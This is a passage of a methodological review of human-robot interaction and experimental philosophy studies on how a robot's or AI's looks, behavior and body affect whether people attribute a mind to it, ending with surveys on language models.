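| Mind rating before the trials | 6.18 against 3.14 | No significant difference |
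| Mind rating after the trials | 5.29 against 3.63 | No significant difference |
| Gaze following | No significant difference | 26.4 ms against 15.4 ms |

Looks therefore affected only the ratings, and reliability affected only gaze following. No interaction was significant. The interaction for ratings made after the trials came close (*p* = .06), but an equally strong one appeared in ratings made before participants had done the trials with the face they were rating, so reliability probably didn't cause it.

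The two changes were too unequal to conclude that looks determine what people say about a robot's mind while behavior determines how they react to it. Anyone can see the difference between the faces at a glance, but participants had to notice for themselves how often the gaze was right. A reliable gaze is also not especially humanlike. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) counts conversation, social signals and following social norms as humanlike behavior. Participants may have followed the reliable gaze as they would follow an arrow that was usually right.

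The design also made an effect of looks easier to detect than an effect of behavior, because each participant saw both faces but only one kind of gaze. For the ratings after the trials, the test of gaze reliability corresponds to a *d* of about 0.27, with a 95 percent interval that reaches about 0.77, so a medium-sized effect of behavior is still possible.

The rating question also favored looks. Abubshait and Wiese acknowledge that the answers probably reflect how much each face resembled the faces of beings with minds, rather than whether participants thought it had a mind.

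The changes in the ratings may reveal more about the effect of behavior than the comparison of reliable and random gaze does. During the trials, the gap between the two faces shrank from 3.04 points to 1.66, because ratings of the humanlike face fell and ratings of the robotlike one rose. Abubshait and Wiese suggest that people were disappointed by the humanlike face's mechanical eye movements and surprised that the robotlike face gave social signals at all. If so, the behavior that changed the mind ratings was common to all four conditions. The rating scale could also explain the changes, because someone who feels they ought to change their answer the second time has more room to go down than up from 6, and the reverse from 3.

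Anyone who pools this study with others should recalculate its effect sizes. The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.34 for the effect of looks before the trials, but the formula, *F* / (*F* + error degrees of freedom), gives 116.07 / (116.07 + 61), or 0.66.

### A robot arm and a curtain

In *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy*, Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati (2016) independently varied the appearance and movement of a robot in the room with participants. Participants played tic-tac-toe against Baxter, an industrial robot about 1.8 meters tall. Some saw its head, torso and both arms, while others saw only one arm because a curtain hid the rest. The arm moved to its target either in a smooth, shallow curve or in a series of short movements at right angles. The researchers also had Baxter cheat once in each session because they worried that people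 would otherwise give it the lowest possible ratings in every condition.

The 34 participants rated Baxter's animacy from 1 to 7, on items such as how lifelike it was and how often it seemed "really alive".

| Average animacy rating | Mechanical movement | Smooth movement |
|---|---|---|
| One arm visible | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Whole upper body visible | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Smooth movement added 1.4 points when people could see the body and nothing when they could see only the arm. Seeing the body didn't make Baxter seem more alive on average, and it made Baxter seem less alive when the arm moved mechanically. Castro-González and colleagues suggest that people noticed a mismatch between a fairly humanlike body and machinelike movement. An experiment that varied only the body could have found that it made Baxter seem slightly more alive or much less alive, depending on how the arm moved.

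This is weak evidence because each condition had only seven to nine people. The interaction just missed significance (*p* = .052), and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 2.9 points. The manipulations also changed more than their labels describe. The smooth movements were quicker and more direct, and people who saw one arm sticking out of a curtain could imagine anything behind it. Seeing something as alive also differs from seeing a mind in it, since few people think plants have minds.

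### Partners who all played at random

Researchers can also hold behavior constant and vary the partner it seems to come from. In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 20 men while they played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other. The men believed they were playing against a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed keys, a childlike humanoid called BARTHOC Jr. and another man. All four partners' choices came from random sequences, and none of the participants reported suspecting this.

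The more humanlike the partner was, the more fun the men had and the more intelligent they thought it was. Activity in two brain regions involved in thinking about other minds, the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex, also increased with the partner's human likeness. But the men cooperated about 40 percent of the time with every partner, so using their choices in the game as the implicit measure would have revealed no difference in how they treated the partners.

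Krach and colleagues attributed the differences in ratings to looks because the partners played alike. However, the participants had already met all four partners around a table, where BARTHOC Jr. turned toward whoever was playing while the Lego arms only pressed keys. The more humanlike robot therefore also behaved in a more humanlike way. What researchers tell people about a partner can also affect brain activity by itself, as *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes in an experiment where the play was identical.

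The experiment is good evidence that people can respond differently to partners that make the same kinds of choices. But the partners' play never varied, so the results can't show whether looks or behavior matters more.

### A sore loser with a forklift

*Beyond human-likeness*, the brain-scan study by Laura Jastrzab and colleagues (2024) mentioned earlier, was a larger version of this comparison. Its 42 participants, all men, played rock-paper-scissors against a woman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot with a forklift and expressive eyes, and a computer algorithm. They first met all the partners in person and played one live round with each. In the scanner, they saw each partner only in videos before and after each set of three games, and the screen during play looked the same for every partner. The researchers fixed the results so that everyone won and lost equally often against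 each partner.

Before collecting data, the team publicly registered a prediction that activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds would be lowest for the computer and rise through the mechanical robot, the humanoid and the woman, in that order. Several regions showed this trend, and so did ratings of the partners' intelligence. The evidence that people attributed more mind to the more humanlike partners rests on these trends, because nobody asked participants directly whether a partner had a mind.

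The participants also found the mechanical robot more fun and more competitive than the humanoid. Its reactions may explain why. After losing, it pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove around in circles, while the humanoid lowered its arms and shook its head. Jastrzab and colleagues therefore swapped the two robots in the trend test so that the partners were ranked by how social they seemed. The new order fit the brain data better, and the team based its conclusion about socialness on that result.

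That analysis was exploratory, since the researchers chose the new order after seeing the same participants' ratings. They also inferred socialness from ratings of fun, competitiveness and sympathy rather than manipulating it, so anything else that differed between the robots could explain the better fit.

The trend test itself is another reason for caution. It multiplies the four averages by −3, −1, 1 and 3 and adds the results. Swapping the two robots in the order changes the total by twice the difference between their averages, while the contributions of the computer and the woman stay the same. The socialness order therefore produces a larger total only if the mechanical robot's average is higher than the humanoid's. It usually was, but the difference was not significant in any of the regions the team had selected.

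The test can also show a trend when only one partner stands out. If the computer and both robots average 0 and the woman averages 1, the total is 3 in either order. Something like this may have happened here, because most of the significant differences were between the woman and the other partners. Comparisons across the whole brain found no region where either robot produced more activity than the computer.

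The two robots still resemble only two of the four combinations in a crossed design: a more humanlike body with restrained reactions, and a machinelike body with lively ones. To compare the effects of looks and behavior, the team would also need a humanoid that throws tantrums and a forklift robot that stays calm when it loses. Saygin's brain-scan study, in which people watched a person, a robot and an android, also lacked one combination, a machinelike body with human movement.

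### A person and a robot doing the same things

In *Mind Perception at Play* (2024), a study in Turkey, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues had a human actor and the humanoid robot Pepper perform the same eight actions live. Four were communicative, such as waving and throwing a kiss, and four were not, such as jogging and drinking. The 160 participants, aged 18 to 73, watched one performer at a time through a transparent screen for six seconds. The screen then turned opaque, and participants chose "high" or "low" for agency in some blocks and for experience in others.

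Participants chose "high" experience more often for the person than for Pepper (*p* = .015), and more often for communicative actions than for other actions (*p* < .001). For agency, neither the performer nor the kind of action significantly affected their choices. They took longer to judge Pepper than the person on both dimensions, which might mean they were less sure.

The experiment paired each performer with each action, but the researchers tested the effects of performer and action separately and didn't report whether they interacted. The results therefore don't show whether waving does more to make people see a mind in a robot than in a person. The performers also differed in much more than looks, because participants already knew that people have feelings.

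That knowledge makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who chooses "low" experience after watching a person jog knows that the person can feel, and is probably judging the action, since jogging expresses less feeling than throwing a kiss. The same participants also rated statements such as "This human/robot can feel hunger" from 1 to 7, which avoids some of this problem (Pekçetin, Acarturk and Urgen, 2024, *Investigating Mind Perception in HRI through Real-Time Implicit and Explicit Measurements*).

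### How to make the two changes comparable

Krach and colleagues wrote that they knew of no method for measuring how humanlike a robot seems, so they had to assume in advance how their partners ranked. A team can do better by running a pilot study to check that the changes in looks and behavior seem equally big to people, since how big a change seems may differ from what the designers intended. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* similarly distinguishes the humanlike features that designers build in from the humanlike qualities that people infer.

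For IVO, one pilot group could look at photos of both faces and rate how human the robot looks. Another could read transcripts of its conversations, without seeing it, and rate how human its behavior is. If the silicone face raises the looks rating by 2 standard deviations but the better memory raises the behavior rating by only 0.8, the team can choose a plainer face, or have IVO bring up visitors' earlier remarks without prompting, until the two changes are about the same size. People in the pilot groups should not take part in the main experiment.

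This makes the comparison fairer but not objective, because a difference of one standard deviation in humanlike looks may not be equivalent to the same difference in humanlike behavior. The team should publish the pilot ratings so that readers can judge the comparison.

The main experiment also has to give looks and behavior the same chance to affect whether visitors see a mind in the robot. If each visitor sees only one kind of behavior, each should see only one face. People take in a face immediately but need time to discover that a robot has a good memory, so they should rate IVO only after it has had several chances to remember or forget. The team can then ask visitors whether they noticed how well it remembered. The outcome measure shouldn't favor either looks or behavior. Asking whether a picture seems to have a mind, for example, favors looks.

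The team could also work out how much of one change has the same effect as a given amount of the other. In the invented table, IVO with the metal face scores 2.0 if it remembers nothing and 3.0 if it remembers everything. If the rating rises steadily in between, remembering 60 percent of what visitors say would raise it to 2.6, the same score as the forgetful robot with the silicone face. This 60 percent figure would stay the same if the team also tested a more lifelike head or a better memory. But ratings may not rise steadily, so the team would have to test several levels of memory, such as 25, 50 and 75 percent.

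## Testing with androids that can pass for people

Nobody would mistake Nao or Pepper for a person, however well it behaves. People may decide what a machine is capable of as soon as they see it, which limits what researchers can learn about behavior from such robots. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, built androids partly to avoid this problem. If a robot looks almost human and people can still tell it is a machine, the reason is more likely to be its behavior.

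### Why researchers wanted androids

Ordinary robots look so mechanical that researchers can't tell whether a finding comes from the robot's looks, its movement or both. Ishiguro and Nishio (2007), in *Building artificial humans to understand humans*, call this the "appearance versus behavior" problem. To solve it, Ishiguro proposes android science, in which engineers use research on people to build more humanlike robots, and psychologists use those robots to study people.

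Karl MacDorman, who worked with Ishiguro in Osaka, proposed in *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* (2005) that a very humanlike robot makes people expect human behavior, mostly without realizing it, so they notice small departures from it. A stiff neck might pass unnoticed on a factory robot but look wrong on an android. On this view, the eerie feeling associated with the uncanny valley is useful, because experimenters can take it as a sign that something about the robot isn't human enough. An ideal android could also repeat a gesture exactly for every participant, or change one detail of it. MacDorman acknowledged that no such android existed or would exist soon.

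The journal *Interaction Studies* (2006) published MacDorman and Ishiguro's fuller proposal with four commentaries, including one on methodological issues in android science.

An android's flaws can cause reactions that have nothing to do with the behavior under study. In an online study, MacDorman showed 63 people a picture of either an android or a young woman, then asked them about politicians. Those who had seen the android liked a charismatic candidate more on average (5.77 against 4.84 on a nine-point scale), as people tend to do after a reminder of death. But this android was switched off and detached from its base, with its eyes rolled up, so it may have looked like a corpse. A working android might not have the same effect.

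Androids also age. Ishiguro and Nishio write that the silicone skin loses its flexibility after a year or two. Epstein (2006) reports in *My Date With a Robot* that the skin shrinks as it dries, which makes the eyes bulge. A team that tests one kind of behavior in the first year and another in the second would therefore be changing the android's looks as well.

### One or two seconds with an android

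Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues (2006), in *Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android*, tested whether small movements help an android pass for a person. They studied how people move their eyes, eyelids, necks and chests while sitting, and programmed the android Repliee Q2 to do the same. Each participant then saw either the android sitting still, the android making these movements, or a person sitting naturally, for one or two seconds. Participants then said whether they had seen a human or a robot.

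People identified the real person as human most often, then the moving android, then the still one. The order was the same at both exposure times, and the researchers report a significant difference between the moving and still androids at two seconds. The effect could be just as large at one second, so this result doesn't show that people need two seconds to notice the movements.

The two androids had the same face, skin and clothes, so the difference between them must come from movement. This is the kind of comparison MacDorman had in mind. It is less clear what people noticed. A figure that never blinks or breathes might look like a mannequin, so almost any movement might have helped. To show that the movements have to be humanlike, researchers would also need to test an android that moves just as much but at mechanically regular intervals.

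In a separate comparison of individual movements, those of the eyelids did most to make the android seem human and likable.

As with IVO, what matters is how often people call the android human compared with the real person.

The design also needs many participants, because each person gives only one yes-or-no answer and may be more suspicious if tested again. If 50 percent of people would take the still android for a human and 80 percent the moving one, a team would need about 39 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Three figures and two exposure times make six groups, or about 234 people.

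Ishiguro has also used a version of the test in which people have two seconds to notice the color of the figure's clothes. This is more like passing someone in a corridor, since people aren't looking for signs of a robot. It also makes the test easier for the android to pass, because people focusing on the clothes notice less about the face.

Noma and colleagues call their procedure the "total Turing test", one of Harnad's names for T3. But unlike T3, their test lasts two seconds at most, depends heavily on looks, and requires no words or deliberate actions, so an android could pass it without being able to pick up a cup.

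In Scientific American's *Android Science*, Ishiguro said that people might mistake an android for a person for two or ten seconds, but not for a whole day. Most visitors to Geminoid HI-1, an android copy of Ishiguro, told him and Nishio that at first they thought somebody was sitting there waiting, but soon realized on a closer look that it was a robot.

In 2007, Ishiguro and Nishio considered conversation the main obstacle to longer interactions with androids, because the AI of the time could not sustain a conversation. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, so researchers can now run longer tests in which the android talks for itself. Its body may then reveal that it is a robot before its conversation does. Ishiguro and Nishio had trouble reproducing the wet surface of the eye, and they think people are more sensitive to the eyes than to any other part of the body.

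### Where people look

Takashi Minato and colleagues used a less direct test, comparing where people looked when facing an android and when facing a person. Ishiguro and Nishio report that people's gaze provided a criterion for how natural a robot seems.

People often look away while they think about how to answer a question, perhaps partly to signal that they are still thinking. That signal would make little sense with a machine, so people who look away from an android as they do from a person may be treating it as a social partner, whatever they would say on a questionnaire. But they may also look away because a face is distracting, and an android's face could be just as distracting even if they see no mind behind it.

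In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* (Fujii, Wu and Minato, 2026), fourteen adults talked with an android and rated how strange and how familiar each of its facial expressions was in the context of the conversation. The researchers tracked the participants' gaze and facial movements for 2.5 seconds after each expression. When an expression seemed strange, participants looked less at the android's mouth and moved their own mouths more.

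If larger studies confirm this, researchers could tell when an android's behavior starts to look wrong to people without interrupting the conversation to ask them. But a strange expression doesn't necessarily make people see less of a mind in the android. People find a colleague who smiles at bad news strange without concluding that the colleague has no feelings.

### The same machine with and without its skin

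Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues (2012), in *The thing that should not be*, changed an android's looks and kept its movements the same. They filmed Repliee Q2 performing eight actions, such as waving, nodding and drinking from a cup. Then they stripped off as much of its surface as they could to expose the wiring and metal, covered the skin they couldn't remove from the face and hands, and filmed the same programmed movements again. They also filmed the woman whose face was used as the mold for the android. She watched each of its actions and then performed it naturally.

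Twenty people watched these clips in a brain scanner, and the researchers could use the data from 19. All the participants knew beforehand which figures were robots, so the experiment tested how people process the movements of a known machine, not whether an android can fool them.

The researchers relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of many brain regions to respond less to something they have just processed. Each two-second clip was equally likely to repeat the previous one or to be new. They measured suppression as the response to new clips minus the response to repeated ones. If a new clip raises the signal by 1.5 percent and a repeated one by 0.7 percent, suppression is 0.8 percentage points.

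The three figures differed in simple visual features such as contrast, which can affect brain activity regardless of what the figure is doing. This is almost certainly why visual areas responded more strongly to the stripped robot. Comparing each figure with its own repetition removes most of this effect.

| Repetition suppression (% signal change) | Stripped robot | Android | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
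| Left anterior intraparietal sulcus | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Right anterior intraparietal sulcus | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Left extrastriate body area | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Right temporo-parietal junction | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The anterior intraparietal sulcus is part of a network that responds when people watch actions. On both sides of the brain, suppression there was significantly stronger for the android than for the person or the stripped robot. In the extrastriate body area, which responds to pictures of bodies, suppression was stronger for the two figures that looked human, the android and the person, than for the stripped robot. Saygin and colleagues describe both figures' differences from the stripped robot as significant, but their table gives a *p* of .07 for the person.

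Saygin and colleagues explain the android's result by prediction. A lifetime of experience leads the brain to expect human movement from a human body and mechanical movement from a machine. The person and the stripped robot both fit these expectations, but the android looks human and moves mechanically, so the brain has more prediction error to process. They suggest that such errors may contribute to the uncanny valley, though they call this a modest contribution to explaining it.

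### The missing fourth version

A full test of this explanation needs a machine that moves like a person. Saygin and colleagues did not have one, and Repliee Q2 could not have served, because its motors cannot exactly match human movement. For the left anterior intraparietal sulcus, the crossed design looks like this:

| | Mechanical movement | Human movement |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical looks | 0.30 | not tested |
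| Human looks | 0.81 | 0.42 |

All three results can be fitted exactly without any effect of mismatch, if human looks increase suppression by 0.51 (0.81 − 0.30) and human movement reduces it by 0.39 (0.81 − 0.42). These two effects predict a suppression of 0.30 − 0.39 = −0.09 for the missing version. If mismatch matters instead, and works in both directions, the missing version should score about as high as the android.

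The mismatch explanation still seems more likely. The alternative implies that suppression would vanish or slightly reverse for a machine that moved like a person, but every figure produced some suppression in every region the researchers examined outside the early visual areas. Mismatch could matter in only one direction, though, if people have firm expectations about how a human body moves and only vague ones about machines. The android might also have held people's attention better because it was the oddest of the three figures. The researchers found no differences in eye movements or in accuracy on a simple memory task, which is some evidence against this.

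A team could make the missing version by recording a person's movements and using them to animate a mechanical body. It would have to animate the other three figures too, so that the new one wasn't the only animated figure. Saygin and colleagues planned to use computer animation to vary looks and movement more finely. In *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain*, Urgen, Kutas and Saygin (2018) report later evidence from electrical brain responses that also supports the idea of a violated prediction. They write that no earlier work had tested this idea directly.

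The results show little about mind attribution. Krach and colleagues found more activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, among other regions, when opponents were more humanlike. Here, suppression in that region did not differ significantly between the three figures. This is weak evidence against a difference, because there were only 19 participants and suppression isn't the same measure as overall activity. The comparison between the android and the stripped robot is still the most useful part of the design for studying mind attribution, because it changes a real robot's looks almost completely while keeping its movements the same. Researchers could show the same clips to people outside a scanner and ask them to rate each figure's agency and experience.

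In a doctoral thesis, Haring (2015) compared four types of robots and found that people assessed them significantly differently, then looked more closely at a humanoid and an android. Haring also used an economic game to measure trust in the android. In such games, a player typically hands over money in the hope that the partner will return a share. Someone who hands money to an android may trust the android or the experimenters who decided what it would do.

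### A faceless robot and a suspicious audience

In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng came close to showing the public the combination missing from Saygin and colleagues' experiment. Its humanoid IRON, which *Xpeng IRON robot cut open in front of everyone* (Reid, 2025) describes as faceless, walked across a stage in Guangzhou so smoothly that some people thought it was a woman in a suit. Others online suggested that a very flexible actor was inside, according to *XPENG Cuts Open Its Lifelike IRON Robot on Stage* (Jungco, 2025). XPeng's staff responded by cutting open the covering of one leg in front of an audience to show the machinery.

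Reports differ on when Xpeng cut open its Iron robot on stage. *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (newmobility.news, 2025) places it at a second demonstration within 24 hours, while *Chinese company creates humanoid robot* (Dao Insights) describes it as part of the original presentation. Dao Insights adds that some skeptics then suggested that Iron was a person with a prosthetic leg.

IRON had no lifelike face, so its walk and body shape probably caused the suspicion. This suggests that a robot can pass for a person without lifelike skin or eyes, at least from a distance and in a setting where a costume is plausible. But nobody counted how many people were fooled, or showed a similar audience the same robot walking stiffly. The story was also good publicity for XPeng, which is a reason not to read much into how widely it spread.

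People's judgments also depend on what they think robots can do. Someone who thinks no robot can walk like that has to conclude that there is a person inside. As more people see robots that can, the same walk may fool fewer people each year. IVO's visitors in Barcelona had the opposite expectation and often mistook a human operator for an AI.

Harnad claims that people don't check each other's insides in everyday life. IRON performed well enough that doubters wanted to see inside it. But they wanted to know whether it was a robot at all, and cutting open its leg can't settle whether a robot has a mind.

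### Being mistaken for a person and being credited with a mind

People who thought the robot IRON was a woman in a suit attributed a mind to the woman. Once they accepted that there was no woman, they may have seen no mind at all. A robot can therefore pass for a person without anyone attributing a mind to a machine, and averages can hide this.

Suppose two groups of 40 people see an android for two seconds and rate how much it can feel. Everyone who takes it for a human gives it a 6, and everyone who recognizes a machine gives it a 2. The first group sees the android sitting still, and 12 people take it for a human. The second group sees it blinking and breathing, and 28 take it for a human.

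| | Still android | Moving android |
|---|---|---|
| Take it for a human (rating 6) | 12 | 28 |
| Recognize a machine (rating 2) | 28 | 12 |
| Average rating | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The movements raised the average by 1.6 points because more people thought they were looking at a human, not because anyone became more willing to believe that a machine can feel.

Conversely, people can respond to an android socially while knowing it is a machine and seeing little mind in it. In *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, people rated an android as less conscious than a reptile, with less free will than a fish and less emotion than a cheetah. Yet some participants who watched videos of its facial expressions spontaneously copied them. They did so more weakly than with a person's expressions, and only with the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. Those who copied the android also rated it as highly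 humanlike, but whether participants copied it did not depend on how much intention they attributed to it.

Mimicry in that experiment was therefore linked to seeing the android as humanlike, not to seeing a mind in it. This is another reason to be wary of mimicry as an implicit measure. Epstein, a psychologist, describes a milder case of responding to an android without seeing a mind in it. Epstein knew that Repliee could only sit and play recorded messages, but still felt "butterflies" standing near it.

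Results from remotely operated androids are harder to interpret because a person is speaking through them. Geminoid HI-1 speaks the words of a hidden operator, often Ishiguro, who reports that visitors got used to this within five minutes and accepted the android as Ishiguro. Many felt uneasy when they realized it was a robot, but the feeling faded as they talked. They had good reason to think there was a mind behind the words, and may have treated the android as an elaborate telephone, a possibility that Ishiguro and Nishio raise themselves.

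In the iCub timing experiment, participants had to identify the controller of an obvious robot. With an android, researchers need to know whether each participant thinks it is a person and, if not, whether they think a person is controlling it. Mind ratings are hard to interpret without this information.

To test whether mistaking an android for a person affects how much mind people later see in it, researchers could let people talk to one for ten minutes, then ask what they think it is and who chose its words. The researchers would then explain that it is a machine running a language model and ask people to rate its agency and experience. A second group would hear the explanation before the conversation. If the two groups give similar ratings, having taken the android for a person probably has little lasting effect. If the first group's ratings are higher, the early mistake may have carried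 over, as when people go on half-believing a story after learning it was false. If they are lower, people may be annoyed at having been fooled, so the questionnaire should also ask about that.

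## Asking whether people think a mind needs a body

Experiments on a robot's presence and looks can't show whether people count its ability to sense and act as part of having a mind, because they leave that ability unchanged. Hriscu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they gave the robot IVO extra movements, but they asked visitors only who was operating it.

Some philosophers describe something without a human body, such as a company, a robot or a ghost, and ask ordinary people which mental states it has. These descriptions, called vignettes, can include machines that nobody can build yet, even a robot that behaves exactly like a person. But readers fill in whatever a vignette leaves out, and not always as the researcher expects.

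### Companies that believe but don't feel

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people about corporations, which gather information and pursue goals but have no biological body. Participants rated sentences about a fictional company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). According to the averages reprinted in Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" scored 6.6, while a sentence in which Acme felt "excruciating pain" scored 2.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe beliefs and intentions to a company but not phenomenal consciousness, meaning states that it feels like something to be in. They attributed this to the company's physical makeup rather than its behavior. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe adds that people ascribed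 thought and planning to both God and Google, but not pleasure or pain.

Acme's lack of a humanlike body did not seem to be why people denied it feelings. Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, and asked whether it could feel happy or sad. Answers averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 for Acme.

Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that a company can't smile, laugh or otherwise behave as if it were overjoyed or in pain. Students in Pittsburgh rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" (2.0) about as low as "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" (1.9), so they may have rejected the depression because they couldn't picture a company with its symptoms. The enchanted chair makes requests and complains when people get them wrong, so readers can easily imagine it acting happy or sad.

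Knobe and Prinz had one result that seemed to avoid this problem, because it compared two sentences about the same company. Acme could be "upset about the court's recent ruling" (5.3) but not "feeling upset" (1.9). Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence gives a reason for the mood. They moved the reason to the other sentence, and the ranking reversed. But their version has the same flaw in the opposite direction. Together, the two studies fill all four cells of a crossed design:

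| Average rating (1 to 7) | With a reason | Without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Upset" | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| "Feeling upset" | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |

A reason raises the average by about 2.2 points (comparing the columns), and the word "feeling" lowers it by about 1.3 (comparing the rows). Every row and column contains one number from each study, so if one study's participants gave higher ratings overall, that difference cancels out. The sentences about regret give nearly the same figures. The word "feeling" therefore probably matters, but much less than the original gap of 3.4 points suggested.

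Sytsma and Machery then tried a fairer comparison. They had 48 people read about a company that ran short of cash, stopped its projects and reflected on its mistakes, which a stockbroker in the story called depression. "Acme Corporation is depressed" averaged 4.1 and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" averaged 4.0. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 1.0, which rules out a gap close to the original one but not a modest gap.

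### A robot that passes the test on paper

The philosopher Bryce Huebner's vignettes are closer to Harnad's robot. In *Finding the Mind in the Body*, Knobe (2011) says that participants imagined a robot that behaves exactly like a human being on every psychological test, so it would more or less pass T3. He reports that people were willing to say that the robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

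Huebner's data are less clear-cut. People were more divided than unwilling to attribute happiness to the robot when it had a computer for a brain. Their answers did not differ significantly from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and neither.

Huebner also varied the body and the brain separately and asked people whether each of the four resulting beings feels pain. Huebner published two of the counts below, and the other two follow from the published test statistics.

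| Being | People who agreed that it feels pain |
|---|---|
| Human body, human brain | 18 of 22 |
| Human body, computer | 11 of 25 |
| Robot body, human brain | 9 of 23 |
| Robot body, computer | 5 or 6 of 25 |

On average, a human body raised agreement by about 32 percentage points and a human brain by about 28, each with a margin of error of about 18 points. For beliefs, agreement did not differ significantly among the four beings.

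Harnad expects that learning about a friend's artificial insides would change nothing important. Huebner's study gives some reason to doubt this. Its readers knew that the being behaved like a person, yet fewer than half agreed that a human body with a computer inside feels pain. But they had read only a paragraph about a stranger, while Harnad has in mind a friend of forty years, and people can doubt that someone feels pain without wanting to take away their civil rights.

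The readers may also have doubted that the robot behaved just like the human. Sytsma and Machery admit that even if a vignette gives the two identical behavior, people may assume that the human can do things the robot can't. If so, part of the gap in Huebner's table comes from imagined differences in what the two can do.

### Nudes and ghosts

Knobe, the psychologist Kurt Gray and three colleagues instead tested whether drawing attention to a human body changes the mind people see in it. They used a book of photographs in which each model appears twice, clothed and naked, with the same pose and facial expression. Each participant saw one photo and judged the model's mental capacities compared with the average person's. People who saw the naked version rated the model lower on agency, such as self-control and planning, but higher on experience, such as fear and pleasure.

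Results like these led some philosophers to the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that people attribute beliefs to anything that behaves the right way, but attribute feelings only to something with the right kind of biological body.

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan disagree. They defend analytic functionalism, the view that people define a mental state by its causes, the behavior it leads to and its effects on other mental states. For pain, these might include injury, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Phelan reports in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that people were no less willing to attribute happiness and anger to a ghost than to a living man, as long as the ghost's states had the right causes and effects.

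*Attribution functionalism* (2026), listed on PhilPeople's *Mark Phelan* page, extends Phelan's earlier criticism. It argues from two new studies that the main embodiment experiments gave the "embodied" character more to do, or more ways of doing it, than the comparison character. The nude photos might have a similar problem, since a naked person can get cold or feel a touch on the skin in ways that a clothed one can't. But it is harder to see why nudity would lower anyone's capacity to plan.

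The ghost result also has a weakness. Ghosts in stories were once people, so readers may assume out of habit that they have human minds, regardless of the causes and effects the vignette describes.

Both sides of this dispute use "body" to mean flesh, but T3 requires sensing and acting, not flesh. Ghosts in most stories can do both, since they notice who enters a room and slam doors. If the embodiment hypothesis is right, people would deny feelings to a metal robot that did everything a person does, which contradicts Harnad's claim that people judge minds by performance. Functionalism fits that claim much better, but it leaves open whether words alone would lead people to see a mind or whether they also expect eyes and hands.

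### What a simple robot can see

Jimmy, a simple robot from later work by Sytsma and Machery, has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In the vignette, it easily completes its task of finding the box of a certain color and putting it in front of a door. Sytsma reports in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that people without training in philosophy tend to accept that Jimmy sees red but deny that it feels pain. When Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to say that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological.

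The philosophers Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that people said "saw" because the survey gave them no other way to say that Jimmy had picked out the right color. When they let participants choose from a list that also included "detected" and "identified", only 28 percent chose "Jimmy saw green". But only 57 percent chose the same statement about Timmy, an ordinary student who did the same task. Since nobody doubts that students can see, something about the list must have discouraged people from choosing "saw".

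When Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people, 42 percent credited Jimmy, the robot, with sight, and 67.5 percent credited Timmy, the student. The gap of about 25 points has a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 45, so people did credit the robot with sight less often. When Sytsma changed the statement to "Jimmy saw the blue box", slightly more than half chose it.

Critics have also objected that "seeing red" is ambiguous. People may mean only that Jimmy's camera registers colors, just as they might say that an automatic door "sees" them coming. Sytsma addresses this objection in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018).

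Jimmy has a camera and arms in every version of the story, so these studies can't show whether having them makes people see more mind in a machine. Testing this would require a version in which Jimmy gets the boxes' positions from a typed list and tells someone else which box to move.

### Language models in a chat window

Language models offer a more realistic test than ghosts, because people talk to them. A chatbot in a text window has no face or body. In an early survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), most of the US participants saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience, and those who used it more often attributed more. But that majority includes anyone who thought consciousness possible but very unlikely.

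Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 US adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 capacities. Three quarters had first watched a video of about five minutes presenting the models as machines, tools or companions. The capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers call cognitive, emotional and physiological.

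| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Lacking a body doesn't stop people from thinking that a system can remember and reason. They give it much less credit for emotions, and almost none for anything bodily. Koban and Banks's participants rated the humanoid Ray higher on feeling, with average ratings all above 2.5 on a scale of the same length. Ray's body might explain the difference, but Ray also had a face, a voice and a hidden human operator, and the two studies used different questions.

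The word "emotional" is a little misleading, because that group of capacities also includes having intentions and holding beliefs. People find it natural to say that a company intends to release a product, yet on average they rate language models near the bottom of the scale for this group. This may be because Knobe and Prinz asked how a sentence sounds, while Chen and colleagues asked what a system really has.

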